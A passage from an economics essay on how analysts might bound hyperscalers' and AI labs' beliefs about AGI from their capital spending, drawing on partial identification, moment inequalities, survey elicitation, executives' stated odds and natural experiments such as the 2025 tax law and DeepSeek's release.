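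The refusal is also uninformative if the firm lacked the money or the chips to expand. The table shows how the range narrows as the analyst assumes more.

| What the analyst assumes | Beliefs consistent with the firm's choices |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing about the payoffs | 0–100% |
| Payoffs are within the ranges above, but the firm may have been unable to expand | 1.4–100% |
| Payoffs are within the ranges above, and the firm was free to expand | 1.4–76.2% |
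| Payoffs are exactly 400 and 60, and 250 and 30, and the firm was free to expand | 11.8–31.8% |
| The firm could buy any amount, and its last unit cost 100 and was worth exactly 325 with AGI and 45 without | 19.6% |

The bottom row gives the most precise answer but is the hardest to believe, because nobody outside a hyperscaler knows what its last data center would be worth after AGI.

Analysts who assume exact payoffs can also contradict one another. One who takes the best payoffs for both investments puts the firm's belief between 1.4% and 12.1%, and one who takes the worst puts it between 37.5% and 76.2%. Manski calls such contradictory predictions "dueling certitudes". The analysts agree about what the firm did, and more data on its spending would not settle their disagreement.

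A range can still be precise enough to act on. Suppose an investor trusts the firm's judgment, knows only that its belief is between 11.8% and 31.8%, and can pay 20 for a claim that pays 100 if AGI arrives. If the investor buys and the firm's belief is 11.8%, the expected loss is 8.2. If the investor declines and the firm's belief is 31.8%, the expected missed gain is 11.8. Manski favors the minimax-regret rule, under which the investor compares the largest expected loss or missed gain from each option and chooses the option where it is smaller. The investor therefore buys.

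### Adding risk, hurdle rates and rivals

The range of 11.8% to 31.8% also assumes that the firm values a dollar equally with and without AGI, uses a 10% discount rate and ignores its rivals. The next table keeps the exact payoffs and relaxes one assumption at a time. It treats the payoffs as money received in year five, discounted to the present at 10%.

| What the analyst allows for | Lowest belief | Highest belief |
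| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing else | 11.8% | 31.8% |
| A dollar may be worth between half and twice as much with AGI | 6.3% | 48.3% |
| A dollar may have any relative value with AGI | Just above 0% | Just below 100% |
| The hurdle rate may be anywhere from 10% to 15% | 11.8% | 43.1% |
| The original capacity may protect up to 40 of existing business, with or without AGI | 0% | 31.8% |
| The original capacity may protect up to 100 of existing business, but only if AGI arrives | 9.1% | 31.8% |
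| Rivals' building may halve the expansion's payoffs | 11.8% | 77.3% |
| The firm may have lacked the money or hardware to expand | 11.8% | 100% |

Risk attitudes widen, in both directions, the range of beliefs consistent with a firm's investment, while a high hurdle rate raises only the upper bound. Rivals can remove the lower bound by threatening the firm's existing business, or raise the upper bound by making further expansion less profitable. If a firm has to protect its business and also can't get enough chips, its investment may therefore reveal nothing about its belief.

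If the analyst allows for the half-to-twice range, the uncertain hurdle rate and the threat to 40 of existing business together, the firm's belief could be anywhere from 0% to 60%.

Evidence about the firm can narrow the range again. If the analyst learned that the hurdle rate was exactly 15%, the range would be 19.1% to 43.1%, because the purchase would also have required a stronger belief.

If the firm considers a range of probabilities and judges each plan by its worst case, both bounds apply to the lowest probability in that range. The highest could be anything above that.

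### Moment inequalities

When an analyst can observe many decisions, the results of those decisions are evidence too. Pakes, Porter and colleagues (2014), in *Moment Inequalities and Their Application*, start from the idea that firms choose whatever they expect to be most profitable. Some choices turn out badly, but if firms' expectations are right on average, good and bad surprises cancel out over many decisions. This gives

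E[profit from the actual choice − profit from an alternative] ≥ 0.

Economists call this a moment inequality because a moment is an average calculated from the data. The researcher looks for every value of an unknown quantity, such as a cost, that satisfies the inequality.

Pakes and colleagues use the method to estimate what it costs a bank to install and run a cash machine. They studied 291 banks in 10 Massachusetts markets in 2002, using an existing model to predict each bank's revenue with different numbers of machines. On average, a bank's last machine should bring in at least what it costs, and one more machine should bring in less. These two conditions put the average cost between roughly $24,500 and $26,500. A standard method, which treats the number of machines as continuous, gave about $28,500.

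The method does not require the researcher to know what information each bank had, or to work out how banks would respond to one another in equilibrium. This would be useful for studying hyperscalers, which may misjudge their rivals. The researcher does have to account for anything the firms know that is missing from the data. For example, companies that have found cheap electricity are more likely to build, so builders' costs will be lower than average. Pakes and colleagues avoid this problem for the lower bound by comparing the number of machines every bank chose with one more, so that hidden cost differences average out to zero. The upper bound relies on the comparison with one fewer, which is impossible for banks with no machines, so it needs the extra assumption that the hidden differences are symmetric around the average.

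The inequalities can also show that an assumption is wrong. When Pakes and colleagues added conditions based on market population, the number of banks and each bank's branches, no cost satisfied all the conditions. A statistical test rejected the assumptions behind the combined estimate.

A more basic difficulty is that AGI arrives for every firm or for none. If 1,000 purchases of capacity, costing 100 each, depended on separate events that each had a 20% chance, they would earn about 128 each on average. If all 1,000 depend on AGI and it does not arrive, each earns 60. A researcher who assumed that surprises cancel out across purchases would then infer a hidden benefit of at least 40 per purchase, even if the firms had correctly judged the chance of AGI to be 20%. Studying more data centers would not help, because the same surprise would affect them all.

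The method also estimates costs by assuming that expectations are right on average, whereas an analyst of AGI beliefs wants to assume the costs and estimate the expectations.

### What exporters know

Moment inequalities can also help test what information firms use. Dickstein and Morales's *What Do Exporters Know?* (2018) applies them to Chilean manufacturers deciding where to export. The study combines customs records from 1995 to 2005 with an annual survey of manufacturing plants. It covers 266 chemical companies with 22 possible destinations and 372 food companies with 34. In the model, a company exports to a country if its expected profit from sales there exceeds the fixed cost of exporting.

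The records show what companies sold but not what they had expected to sell. Dickstein and Morales therefore estimated the fixed costs under three assumptions about companies' forecasts. Two of the assumptions involve the same three facts: the distance to the country, Chile's exports to it in the company's sector the year before, and the company's domestic sales the year before. The results below are for chemical companies, and the ranges are 95% confidence sets.

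| Assumption about forecasts | Argentina | Japan | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Companies foresee market conditions perfectly | $868,000 | $2,621,000 | $1,645,000 |
| Companies use only the three facts | $349,000 | $1,069,000 | $668,000 |
| Companies know at least the three facts | $80,000–103,000 | $309,000–414,000 | $181,000–240,000 |

The estimated cost of exporting is about six to 11 times as high under the assumption of perfect foresight as in the bottom row. If a company stayed out of a profitable market because it did not see the opportunity, a researcher who assumes it saw the opportunity will conclude that entry was very expensive. Similarly, an analyst who assumes that hyperscalers foresaw the boom in AI demand might blame their flat spending before 2024 on high costs or shortages, when they may not have expected it.

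For the bottom row, Dickstein and Morales replace each company's unknown forecast with its actual revenue, which equals the forecast plus an error that averages zero. Because the functions in the inequalities curve upward, this replacement can only loosen the inequalities, so the true cost still satisfies them. The middle row assumes that companies use only the three facts, which is a special case of the bottom row's assumption that they know at least those facts. The middle row's estimates still lie above the bottom row's ranges, which can happen because a wrong assumption about what companies know biases a single estimate.

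The bottom row still depends on the strong assumptions that companies' forecasts are right on average, that hidden differences in fixed costs follow a known type of distribution, and that one-fifth of export revenue is profit before fixed costs.

Dickstein and Morales then tested what companies knew. They rejected perfect foresight in both industries, but the data were consistent with all companies knowing the three facts. The data were also consistent with large companies knowing how favorable each foreign market had been the year before, even if they hadn't exported there. Most tests rejected this for small companies. The model predicts that if all chemical companies knew only the three facts and then also got this information, they would enter 3.5–5.7% fewer markets but their total exports would rise by 6.4–9.5%, because fewer companies would choose the wrong markets.

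A similar test might show whether hyperscalers use particular information, such as AI labs' future orders, when they set their budgets. But two hyperscalers with the same information could still disagree about AGI.

### Staying close to a benchmark

Another way to narrow a range is to exclude beliefs that differ too much from a benchmark. Chen, Hansen and Hansen (2020), in *Robust identification of investor beliefs*, do this for financial markets. Their benchmark is rational expectations, under which investors' probabilities match long-run frequencies in the data. They allow investors to depart from it by adding a factor N to the usual pricing equation:

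E[N × M × R] = 1.

Here R is an asset's return, including the original investment, and M, as before, is the value of a future dollar relative to a dollar today. N is 2 for an outcome that investors think is twice as likely as the benchmark implies, and it averages 1. Many versions of N usually satisfy the equation, so Chen and colleagues limit the average distance from the benchmark, which they measure by relative entropy:

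E[N × log N].

They find the smallest distance that can explain the prices, allow slightly more, and calculate the highest and lowest expectations that remain possible.

They illustrate the method with quarterly US returns from 1954 to 2016. They set relative risk aversion at 1, rather than explaining high stock returns by strong risk aversion, and ask what investors must have believed. With risk aversion that low, investors must have expected lower stock returns than they got. In the beliefs closest to the benchmark, the market spends only 4% of the time in the state where dividends are highest relative to prices, compared with 27% in the data. These beliefs are pessimistic because returns tend to be higher in that state.

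The smallest distance was 0.0284 a quarter. At that distance, it takes about 24 quarters of data to halve the chance of wrongly rejecting the benchmark. Chen and colleagues then allowed distances up to 20% larger, a choice they call "a bit arbitrary", and leave readers to judge whether investors' beliefs could plausibly have been that far from the historical record.

They say that the method also applies to companies' investment decisions. In the running example, suppose the benchmark probability of AGI is b and the firm's own probability is p. The distance between them is

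p × ln(p/b) + (1 − p) × ln[(1 − p)/(1 − b)].

If the benchmark belief b is 5%, the closest belief that justifies the purchase is 11.8%, at a distance of 0.0355 from b. Allowing a 20% greater distance raises the limit to 0.0426. The table applies that limit to three benchmarks.

| Benchmark probability of AGI | Beliefs that justify the purchase and stay within the limit |
| --- | --- |
| 2% | None |
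| 5% | 11.8–12.5% |
| 20% | 11.8–32.4% |

The range in the 5% row is narrow because the analyst required the firm to stay close to 5%, so it mostly reflects the benchmark. Chen and colleagues can take their benchmark from 62 years of returns. AGI has no such record, so an analyst would have to choose a benchmark and decide how far from it a sensible company might be.

### What an analyst of AI capex would need

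The most valuable missing data are on investments companies turned down. Hyperscalers publish what they spend but rarely what they rejected or why. Board proposals could show both, along with the profits managers expected under different assumptions about AI.

Suppose such records showed two more decisions by the firm in the running example, each on whether to spend 100. The firm bought a building worth 220 with AGI and 80 without it, which implies a belief of at least 14.3%. It rejected a power plant worth 500 with AGI and nothing without it, which implies a belief of at most 20%. The range would narrow from 11.8–31.8% to 14.3–20%. If the firm had also bought something that required a belief of at least 35%, no single belief would fit all its decisions, and the analyst would know that at least one assumption was wrong.

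These decisions must all reflect the same belief, so an analyst can't simply combine decisions from different years or companies. Under the payoffs assumed earlier, Apple's decision not to build would imply that it puts the probability of AGI at no more than 37.5%, but it would not bound Amazon's estimate. The analyst would also need evidence that the company was free to choose differently, such as loan offers it declined or chips it could have bought.

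The lower bound, like the break-even probability, is more sensitive to ordinary demand than to the returns from AGI. In the example with uncertain payoffs, narrowing the range of values without AGI from 40–90 to 55–65 raises the lower bound from 1.4% to 4.8%, while narrowing the range with AGI from 200–800 to 300–500 raises it only to 2.4%. Customer contracts can help narrow the range without AGI, because they show how much revenue a data center will earn whether or not AGI arrives, provided the customer can pay.

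Moment inequalities could help here too. Demand for ordinary cloud computing differs between regions, so surprises in one place may partly offset surprises in another. Hyperscalers don't publish costs and revenue for individual data centers, but a researcher who had those figures might be able to estimate what capacity is worth without AGI and use that estimate to bound beliefs about AGI.

None of the attempts described so far to infer beliefs from AI capex uses these methods. Wachter and Wachter come closest, since they test several sets of assumptions, but they settle on 2.7 instead of reporting the full range of productivity gains consistent with the spending.

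## Combining stated forecasts with observed spending

Board records would narrow the range of beliefs that fit a company's spending, but outsiders rarely see them. Executives do talk publicly about AGI, and a few give odds. If an analyst accepts those odds as the company's belief, the company's spending becomes evidence about other factors, such as how it values money after AGI or whether it is short of funds.

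### Asking for probabilities

*Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) makes the general case for asking people for their probabilities and combining the answers with their choices. Economists who study choices under uncertainty usually assume that people's expectations are correct, then infer what they want from their choices. Manski finds this assumption generally implausible, because people forming expectations face the same problems of inference as economists, who often disagree.

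One of his examples is the ultimatum game. A proposer offers to split a sum of money with a responder, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, which experimental economists have taken as a sign that they care about fairness. The table shows the best offer out of $100 for six kinds of proposer. The fair proposers care equally about both players' payoffs.

| What the proposer believes about acceptance | Selfish proposer offers | Fair proposer offers |
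| --- | --- | --- |
| The chance rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for half | $25 | $50 |
| The chance rises from zero for an offer of nothing to 100% for half | $50 | $50 |
| The chance rises from zero for an offer of nothing to 100% for everything | $50 | $67 |

Four of the six offer $50, so we can't tell from an even split whether the proposer is fair. Asking proposers what they believe would let us tell in the first and third rows, but not in the second, where both kinds make the same offer. A stated belief may add just as little in the running example. If a firm gives AGI a 50% chance and buys the capacity, we learn only that it values a dollar with AGI at least 2/15 as much as a dollar without it.

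People can answer questions about probability, though not always well. In a 1994 US survey, men in the labor force put their chance of losing their job within a year at 15% on average, and women put it at 21%. A year later, 18% of each group in a new sample reported having been out of work and looking for a job. Respondents to the same survey put their chance of being burgled at 16–17%, when the true rate was 3–5%. In another survey, 15- and 16-year-olds did far worse. They put their chance of dying before age 20 at 20%, when the historical rate was 0.4%.

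Manski's method requires only that people report what they really think, so it still works when their forecasts are inaccurate in this way. The researcher still has to make assumptions about preferences that the researcher cannot test with the data.

Some people say "50%" when they mean that they have no idea. Manski suggests letting respondents give a range, so that someone with no idea can answer "0 to 100 percent". A later review, *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, also covers research that questions how well definite probabilities describe people's beliefs.

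### Whether stated beliefs predict action

The closest evidence about companies comes from *Expectations and Investment* (Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer, 2016). It uses a quarterly Duke University survey in which chief financial officers forecast how much their company's earnings and capital spending will change over the next 12 months.

| | All companies combined | Individual companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
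| Sample for planned investment | 56 quarters | 850 observations of 194 companies, 2005–2012 |
| Rise in planned investment growth per extra point of expected earnings growth | 0.6 points | 0.4 points |
| Rise in actual investment growth over the next year | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |

The relationship held with controls for Tobin's Q, cash flow, uncertainty and other common explanations of investment. For all companies combined, expectations and a time trend explained 62% of the variation in planned investment growth. But at individual companies, expectations explained only about 10%, after allowing for lasting differences between companies. A finance chief's forecast is therefore a weak guide to how much that company will invest, which is a problem when the question concerns only five companies.

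Causation could also run the other way, since a company that plans to invest more may expect higher earnings as a result. Gennaioli and colleagues think this is unlikely, because new capital takes time to produce anything and because chief financial officers who were more optimistic about the US economy also planned more investment. This problem is more serious for an AI lab, because buying more computing power might reasonably lead it to expect AGI sooner.

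Past profits predicted the errors in the finance chiefs' forecasts, which suggests that the chiefs extrapolated from recent results. If hyperscalers do the same, an analyst could measure their beliefs correctly and still get a poor forecast of AGI.

Individual investors act on their beliefs too, but much less strongly than standard theory predicts. In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2019) surveyed Vanguard clients and matched their answers to their accounts. The 2020 revision covers 46,419 responses between February 2017 and June 2020, from clients whose Vanguard holdings averaged more than half a million dollars. Investors who expected stock returns to be one percentage point higher held 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolio in stocks. A standard model predicts a response about ten times as large.

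An analyst who used that model to infer beliefs from portfolios would mistake a ten-point difference in expected returns for a one-point difference. Among investors who paid attention, traded often, felt confident and held tax-advantaged accounts, the response of portfolios to expected returns was about three times the average. A hyperscaler's finance department probably resembles these investors more than it resembles the average saver, but nobody has measured how strongly its spending responds to its expectations.

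Changes in belief also did little to predict when investors traded, but they helped predict the direction and size of the trades. Companies may behave similarly if they revise their budgets only at set times. A chief executive might become much more confident about AGI in February without changing that year's capex.

These studies compare people who already hold different beliefs, so something else about those people might explain their choices. An experiment can avoid this problem. *Inflation Expectations and Firm Decisions* (Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Ropele, 2020) uses a survey that repeatedly gave a random subset of firms information about recent inflation and gave the others none. Firms that came to expect higher inflation raised their prices and sought more credit, but cut employment and capital. When interest rates were as low as the central bank could set them, firms raised prices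 by more and no longer cut employment.

Beliefs cause firms to act, but the direction of their response can depend on how managers think the event will affect their business. A company that became more confident about AGI might invest less if it expected AGI to make its products worthless.

### Amodei's odds in the running example

Dario Amodei has given unusually specific odds. In February 2026, Patel asked him when an AI would be as useful as a human video editor with six months on the job. Amodei tied his answer to the arrival of a "country of geniuses in a data center". His hunch, which he called "more like a 50/50 thing", was that this would take one to two years, or perhaps one to three. He put the chance of it happening within ten years at 95% or 99%.

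Earlier in the interview, Amodei had put the ten-year figure at 90%. He took off about five points for disruptions such as an invasion of Taiwan, and another five for tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel. Raising the probability from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds by 11. The "50/50" may be one of the vague answers that Manski warns about, since Amodei called it a hunch.

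Suppose the firm in the running example says that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within the capacity's life, but still declines to buy. If the payoffs are right and the firm cares only about money, it must value a dollar if AGI arrives at less than 2/15 of a dollar if it doesn't, be short of money or hardware, or not believe its own forecast. The table adds explanations from earlier sections and shows how large each would have to be to account for the decision on its own.

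| Explanation for declining at a stated 50% | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Money matters less after AGI | A dollar with AGI is worth under 13 cents of a dollar without it |
| AGI pays less than the analyst thinks | The capacity is worth under 140 with AGI, instead of 400 |
| The company demands a high return | Its hurdle rate is above about 30%, if the capacity pays 644 with AGI or 97 without it in year five (worth 400 and 60 today at 10%) |
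| The purchase could ruin the company | It would lose other business worth more than 260 if AGI did not arrive in time |
| The company judges by the worst case | The lowest probability it considers is below 11.8% |
| The company cannot buy | Money or hardware has run out |
| The statement is not its real belief | Its real probability is below 11.8% |

The first explanation is less extreme than it sounds. If AGI doubled the owners' consumption, relative risk aversion of about 3 would make a dollar worth that little to them.

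Amodei's odds imply a more than 50% chance that AGI arrives within a server's six-year life. If the annual chance is constant over the first three years and again over the next seven, 50% by year three and 95% by year ten imply about 81% by year six, or 75% if the year-ten figure is 90%. At 81%, a firm would decline the investment only if it valued a dollar with AGI at about 3 cents or less, which would require relative risk aversion of about 5.

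Anthropic has bought a great deal of computing, so the refusal in the example corresponds to the additional capacity it chose not to buy. Amodei attributed that decision partly to slow adoption, and his odds allow a rough test of this explanation. The table uses the earlier servers, which cost 100 and earn 10 a year without AGI, plus an extra 85 a year once customers have adopted it. Earnings are not discounted.

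| Years between AGI and adoption | Expected earnings over six years |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 269 |
| 1 | 206 |
| 2 | 151 |
| 3 | 109 |
| 4 | 78 |
| 5 | 60 |

The servers are worth buying if adoption takes up to three years, but not if it takes four. Amodei was skeptical of a five-year delay and found it hard to see how AI could fail to bring in trillions of dollars of revenue before 2030. If the example's payoffs are roughly right, slow adoption alone would not have stopped him from buying more. Fear of ruin or a limit on funding fits his statements better.

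### Forecasts from other executives

Few other executives have attached odds to a date. These are the dated forecasts from people who control large AI budgets, or depend on them, that this comparison can use:

| Who and when | What they forecast | Stated probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mark Zuckerberg, September 2025 | Superintelligence might be possible in three years instead of five | None |
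| Dario Amodei, January 2026 | Models at the level of Nobel laureates across several fields within one to two years | None |
| Dario Amodei, February 2026 | A "country of geniuses" within one to three years | About 50% |
| Andy Jassy, 2026 | $1 trillion of annual AWS revenue in five to 10 years | None |

Zuckerberg's remark shows that he took a three-year timeline seriously but not that he expected it, and Jassy's forecast is about cloud revenue, not AGI. Amodei's odds can't substitute for Zuckerberg's or Jassy's, because he doesn't set Meta's or Amazon's budget. Executives may disagree as persistently as investors do. Giglio and colleagues found that lasting differences between individuals accounted for 40–60% of the variation in investors' beliefs, while changes in the average belief over time accounted for only about 5%.

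The forecasts also describe different events, so their wording matters. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of lines of code within three to six months. He told Patel that this had happened at Anthropic and many of its customers, but that people had misread it as a prediction that companies would need 90% fewer programmers. He placed several milestones between those two, including AI that writes all the code, then AI that does 90% of programmers' tasks from start to finish, then AI that does all of today's tasks.

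A data center would earn very different amounts at each of these stages. An analyst who combined the probability of reaching the first stage with the payoff from the last would greatly overestimate how much a company should want to invest.

### Why executives might shade their forecasts

An AI lab that has to keep raising money benefits if investors think AGI is near. Predicting that AGI is near also helps a lab recruit, because many researchers want to work on the most important systems. Meta depends less on outside investors but competes for the same researchers. These incentives probably make public forecasts too early on average.

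Executives also have a reason to sound careful about spending, because investors want to know that the company will survive. Amodei contrasted Anthropic with competitors that, in his impression, had not "written down the spreadsheet". Patel pointed out that Anthropic had told investors it planned to become profitable in 2028, just when a believer in AGI might want to reinvest everything. Amodei replied that labs buy computing in advance, so they make a profit when they have underestimated demand and a loss when they have overestimated it. On that account, readers can infer little from a profit forecast about when the company expects AGI.

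Concerns about regulation could push executives' stated forecasts either way. An executive who wants governments to prepare has reason to emphasize early dates, and Amodei described his remarks as a "message of urgency". An executive who fears new restrictions may prefer to talk about useful products and not mention AGI.

Public filings have a different bias. US investors can sue a company over materially misleading statements, so lawyers add warnings about anything that might go wrong. The law protects many forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, though not those in initial public offerings. A warning that AGI may never arrive is weak evidence of doubt, because the lawyers would probably include it whatever the executives believed.

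We can add exaggeration to the running example. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 50% chance has odds of 1. Let b be the factor by which the firm overstates its odds, and λ the value of a dollar with AGI relative to a dollar without it. A firm that states 50% and declines must satisfy

λ/b < 2/15.

If the firm is honest, b is 1 and λ must be below 0.13 to explain the refusal. If the firm states three times its real odds, its real belief is 25% and λ need only be below 0.4. If b is above 7.5, exaggeration explains the refusal even when a dollar is worth the same in both cases. The stated forecast helps to estimate λ only if the analyst has an independent reason to trust it.

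### Asking about a proxy event

Paying executives for accurate forecasts would discourage exaggeration, but λ would then distort their forecasts in the same way it distorts the investment. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a common way to pay for forecasts, respondents lose more money the further their stated probability is from what happens. Tsakas shows that if respondents are otherwise indifferent to risk, the odds they report under this rule equal the odds they actually believe multiplied by λ. An executive who believes the probability is 50% and has a λ of 2/15 would report 11.8%, which is the break-even probability.

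The proxy method avoids this by never asking for the probability of AGI. In the drug trial described earlier, the proxy was whether a patient received the drug or a placebo. Tsakas also explains how a researcher can construct a proxy when no convenient one exists. For AGI, it might work like this:

1. The researcher asks several experts whether AGI will arrive by 2032, and puts a green ball in an urn for each yes and a red ball for each no.
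2. The researcher adds equal numbers of green and red blanks, which represent nobody's forecast.
3. The researcher draws a ball, tells the executive that it is green, and says that half of the green balls are real forecasts.
4. The executive gives two probabilities that this ball is a real forecast, one supposing that AGI arrives by 2032 and the other supposing that it doesn't.

Suppose the answers are 70% if AGI arrives and 45% if it doesn't. Their weighted average is the known 50% only if the executive, having seen the green ball, gives AGI a 20% chance. The chance that AGI arrives and the ball is a blank is then 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. Dividing this by the 50% chance of a blank gives a 12% chance of AGI if the ball is a blank. A blank gives no information about AGI, so the executive's estimate before the draw was also 12%.

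The researcher pays for the first answer only if AGI arrives and for the second only if it doesn't, so the executive never has to compare the value of a dollar in a world with AGI to its value in a world without it. Tsakas suggests using the method on financial analysts whose own investments are hidden, and executives with large shareholdings are in a similar position.

The method has four requirements. Once executives know whether AGI has arrived, they must not care which kind of ball it was. They must also accept the stated 50%, learn nothing from a blank, and think that the experts' forecasts contain some information. The researcher has to assume the first three requirements but, given the first, can use the answers to test the fourth.

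Small errors in the answers can also change the inferred belief a lot. If the executive said 44% instead of 45%, the inferred belief would be 14%, and if they said 46%, it would be 10%. The problem is worse if the executive thinks the experts do barely better than chance. With answers of 55% and 49%, the inferred belief is 15%, but changing the 49% to 48% raises it to 26%.

A company could run this exercise with its finance staff, but the payments would have to wait until 2032, and an executive who thought money would be worthless after AGI would have no financial reason to answer the first question carefully. If the answers were public, executives would also have an incentive to impress investors, recruits and regulators, because the proxy corrects only for the value of money. A confidential survey seems more realistic, on terms similar to the Duke survey, which doesn't require finance chiefs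 to identify themselves.

The answers would have to come from the people whose beliefs determine the budget, which at Meta means mainly Zuckerberg. A company with a divided board may have no single person to ask, and a staff survey could measure employees' beliefs accurately without explaining the company's capex.

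## Events that change beliefs or constraints separately

Even without honest answers from executives, an analyst can learn from events that change only one cause of a company's spending. For example, if a company's finances improve for a reason unrelated to AI, any rise in its capex shows how its investment responds to having more money.

### The exclusion restriction

Suppose a company's investment I depends on its belief in AGI, B, in percentage points, and on the funds it can raise, F:

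I = k + aB + cF

ΔI = aΔB + cΔF

Here k is what the company would invest for other reasons, and Δ is the change after an event. If an event raises F by 20 without changing B, and investment rises by 10, then c is 0.5.

The assumption that the event did not change the company's belief is an exclusion restriction, like the one Aguirregabiria and Magesan made about restaurants. Suppose a is 2 and the event also made the company 5 points more confident in AGI. Investment would rise by 20, and an observer who ignored the change in belief would estimate c as 1, twice its true value.

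When an event changes only a company's belief, the resulting change in investment equals aΔB. To find a, the analyst also has to know how much the belief changed. For example, when investment rises by 10, a is 2 if the company's confidence rose by 5 points, but 1 if it rose by 10 points.

### Oil prices and pension contributions

Oil prices collapsed in 1986, leaving oil companies that also owned unrelated businesses with less cash to share among their units. Lamont (1997), in *Cash Flow and Investment*, used this to test whether funding affects investment. Cheap oil should not make an unrelated business less profitable, so if that business invests less, it is probably because its parent has less money. The oil companies cut their non-oil investment significantly compared with the median in the same industries. The cuts were concentrated in units that the rest of the company had subsidized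 in 1985.

Schnure (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, questioned whether the 26 companies were short of money. If a company had enough cash in 1985 and too little in 1986, its total investment should have fallen by less than its cash flow. Only 12 companies fit that pattern. Cash flow rose at six, including DuPont, where it went up by more than $750 million while capital spending fell by $309 million. Seven others cut spending by far more than they lost in cash flow, and one spent more. The group's cash and liquid securities grew to $31.5 billion, or 124% of its capital spending, and more than half of the companies bought back shares.

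Schnure concludes that most of the companies simply wanted to invest less. That would break the exclusion restriction, because the oil shock would have coincided with a change in how the companies viewed their opportunities. The same objection applies to hyperscalers, which can also borrow or sell shares when cash runs short.

Joshua Rauh's *Investment and Financing Constraints* (2006) used pension rules. A US company whose pension fund falls far enough short of its obligations must pay in extra money, and the required payment jumps at certain thresholds. Rauh could therefore compare companies with similar prospects but different required payments. He found that capital spending fell by 60 to 70 cents for each dollar of required contributions, according to *Does Earnings Management Relieve the Negative Effects of Mandatory Pension Contributions?*

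Bakke and Whited (2012), in *Threshold Events and Identification*, traced this result to a few companies that had severely underfunded pensions and differed sharply from the rest. When they looked only at companies near the thresholds, required contributions reduced hiring and research spending but had no effect on capital investment. A rule that looks arbitrary can still mostly affect companies that were already in trouble.

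A comparable event for a hyperscaler would be a large loss or windfall outside AI. Alphabet's payment of a European Commission fine in the third quarter of 2026 is one candidate, since it used cash without obviously changing the prospects for AI. Fitzgerald reports that Alphabet left its capex guidance for the year unchanged. But a company that can raise tens of billions of dollars from investors would probably not cancel a data center to pay a fine, so the unchanged guidance is weak evidence of how Alphabet would respond to a serious shortage of funds.

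### What tax write-offs do to investment

*Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior* (Zwick and Mahon, 2017) studies "bonus depreciation", which lets companies deduct more of the cost of equipment in the year they buy it. A company that buys $1 million of computers can normally deduct $200,000 in the first year and the rest over the next five. At the 35% tax rate in force during the period studied, the deductions save $350,000 in tax, with a present value of $311,000 at a 7% discount rate. A 50% bonus raises the first-year deduction to $600,000. The total saving is the same, but the company gets $140,000 more of it in the first year, which raises its present value by $20,000, or 2% of the purchase price.

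Companies that buy long-lived equipment gain more from bonus depreciation, because they would otherwise wait longer for their deductions. Zwick and Mahon used data on more than 120,000 firms to compare them with companies that buy short-lived equipment. The bonus raised eligible investment by 10.4% between 2001 and 2004 and by 16.9% between 2008 and 2010, relative to investment that benefited less. It had no detectable effect on ineligible spending, which makes it less likely that the companies' prospects had changed for some other reason.

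Small firms responded 95% more than big ones. Firms responded only when bonus depreciation cut their tax bill immediately, even though those with losses could save the deductions for later years. This suggests immediate cash matters, although Zwick and Mahon note that fixed costs of investing could explain part of the pattern.

The method measures only differences between companies, so it would miss effects that all of them share. For example, if a tax break led every hyperscaler to order more chips while chipmakers were already sold out, the extra orders might raise prices without increasing the number of chips.

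### The 2025 tax law

In July 2025 a new US law restored full first-year write-offs. Servers, networking equipment and cooling equipment qualify, Quartz reports. Morgan Stanley estimated that the law's tax changes would add more than $70 billion to the 2025 free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple, according to Kawa of Sherwood News.

This law is the most promising of the recent events for AI capex, because Congress did not pass it in response to news about AGI. But it made equipment cheaper as well as providing cash. With a 21% tax rate and the same 7% discount rate, a full write-off on $1 million of servers saves $168,000 more tax in the first year than the normal schedule, and is worth about $23,000 more overall. In the running example, that would reduce the cost from 100 to 97.7 and the break-even probability from 11.8% to 11.1%. The actual change in 2025 was smaller,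 because part of an earlier bonus was still in force.

Other things changed at about the same time:

- The law made domestic research spending fully deductible at once, which gave the same companies more cash whether or not they built data centers.
- It phased out credits for solar panels and batteries, according to BDO's *4 Key OBBBA Provisions Data Centers Need to Know*, which could make powering a data center more expensive.
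- The government also announced an AI Action Plan that July, so companies may have expected more political support for AI.

Companies could also have started responding before July. Lawmakers backdated the write-offs to January 2025, and the president had previewed them in a speech to Congress that spring, as Michel explains in *The “Windfall” Narrative Around OBBBA Expensing Misses the Point*.

Soon after the law passed, Google raised its investment plans by $10 billion, according to TechInsights' *US Datacenter Investments Get a Big Beautiful Boost* (2025). Alphabet attributed the increase to demand for cloud services. Bloomberg Law's *Companies Reap Tax Boon as Law's Boost for Investment Kicks In* (2025) reports that by November, Meta was among the companies whose capital spending had grown faster since the law passed.

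The law can explain only a small part of the boom. Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* (2025) estimates that permanent write-offs and two related provisions would raise US investment by 1.5%. Even a 16.9% response, the larger of Zwick and Mahon's estimates, would have added about $64 billion to the five hyperscalers' 2025 capex, whereas Wachter and Wachter's figures show their capex increasing by $374 billion between 2025 and 2026.

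### DeepSeek's release

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model in January 2025 and let anyone download it. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for the underlying model cost under $6 million. A week after the release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day.

This event could have made executives think that AGI was closer, that each step toward it needed fewer chips, that free models would push prices down, or that cheaper AI would attract many more customers. Some of these beliefs would raise the value of a data center and others would lower it. Suppose a firm raised its probability of AGI from 15% to 20% but cut the payoff with AGI from 400 to 300 because it expected more competition. If the payoff without AGI stayed at 60, the capacity's expected value would fall from 111 to 108. An observer who assumed that only the probability had changed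 would infer that it had fallen to about 14%.

The companies did not retreat. Meta had announced its 2025 plan three days before the fall in share prices and kept it afterward, while Alphabet and Amazon announced theirs in early February. All three went on to spend more than they had planned:

| Company | Plan for 2025, $ billions | Capex in 2025, $ billions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | About 100 | 132 |
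| Alphabet | 75 | 91 |
| Meta | 60–65 | 72 |

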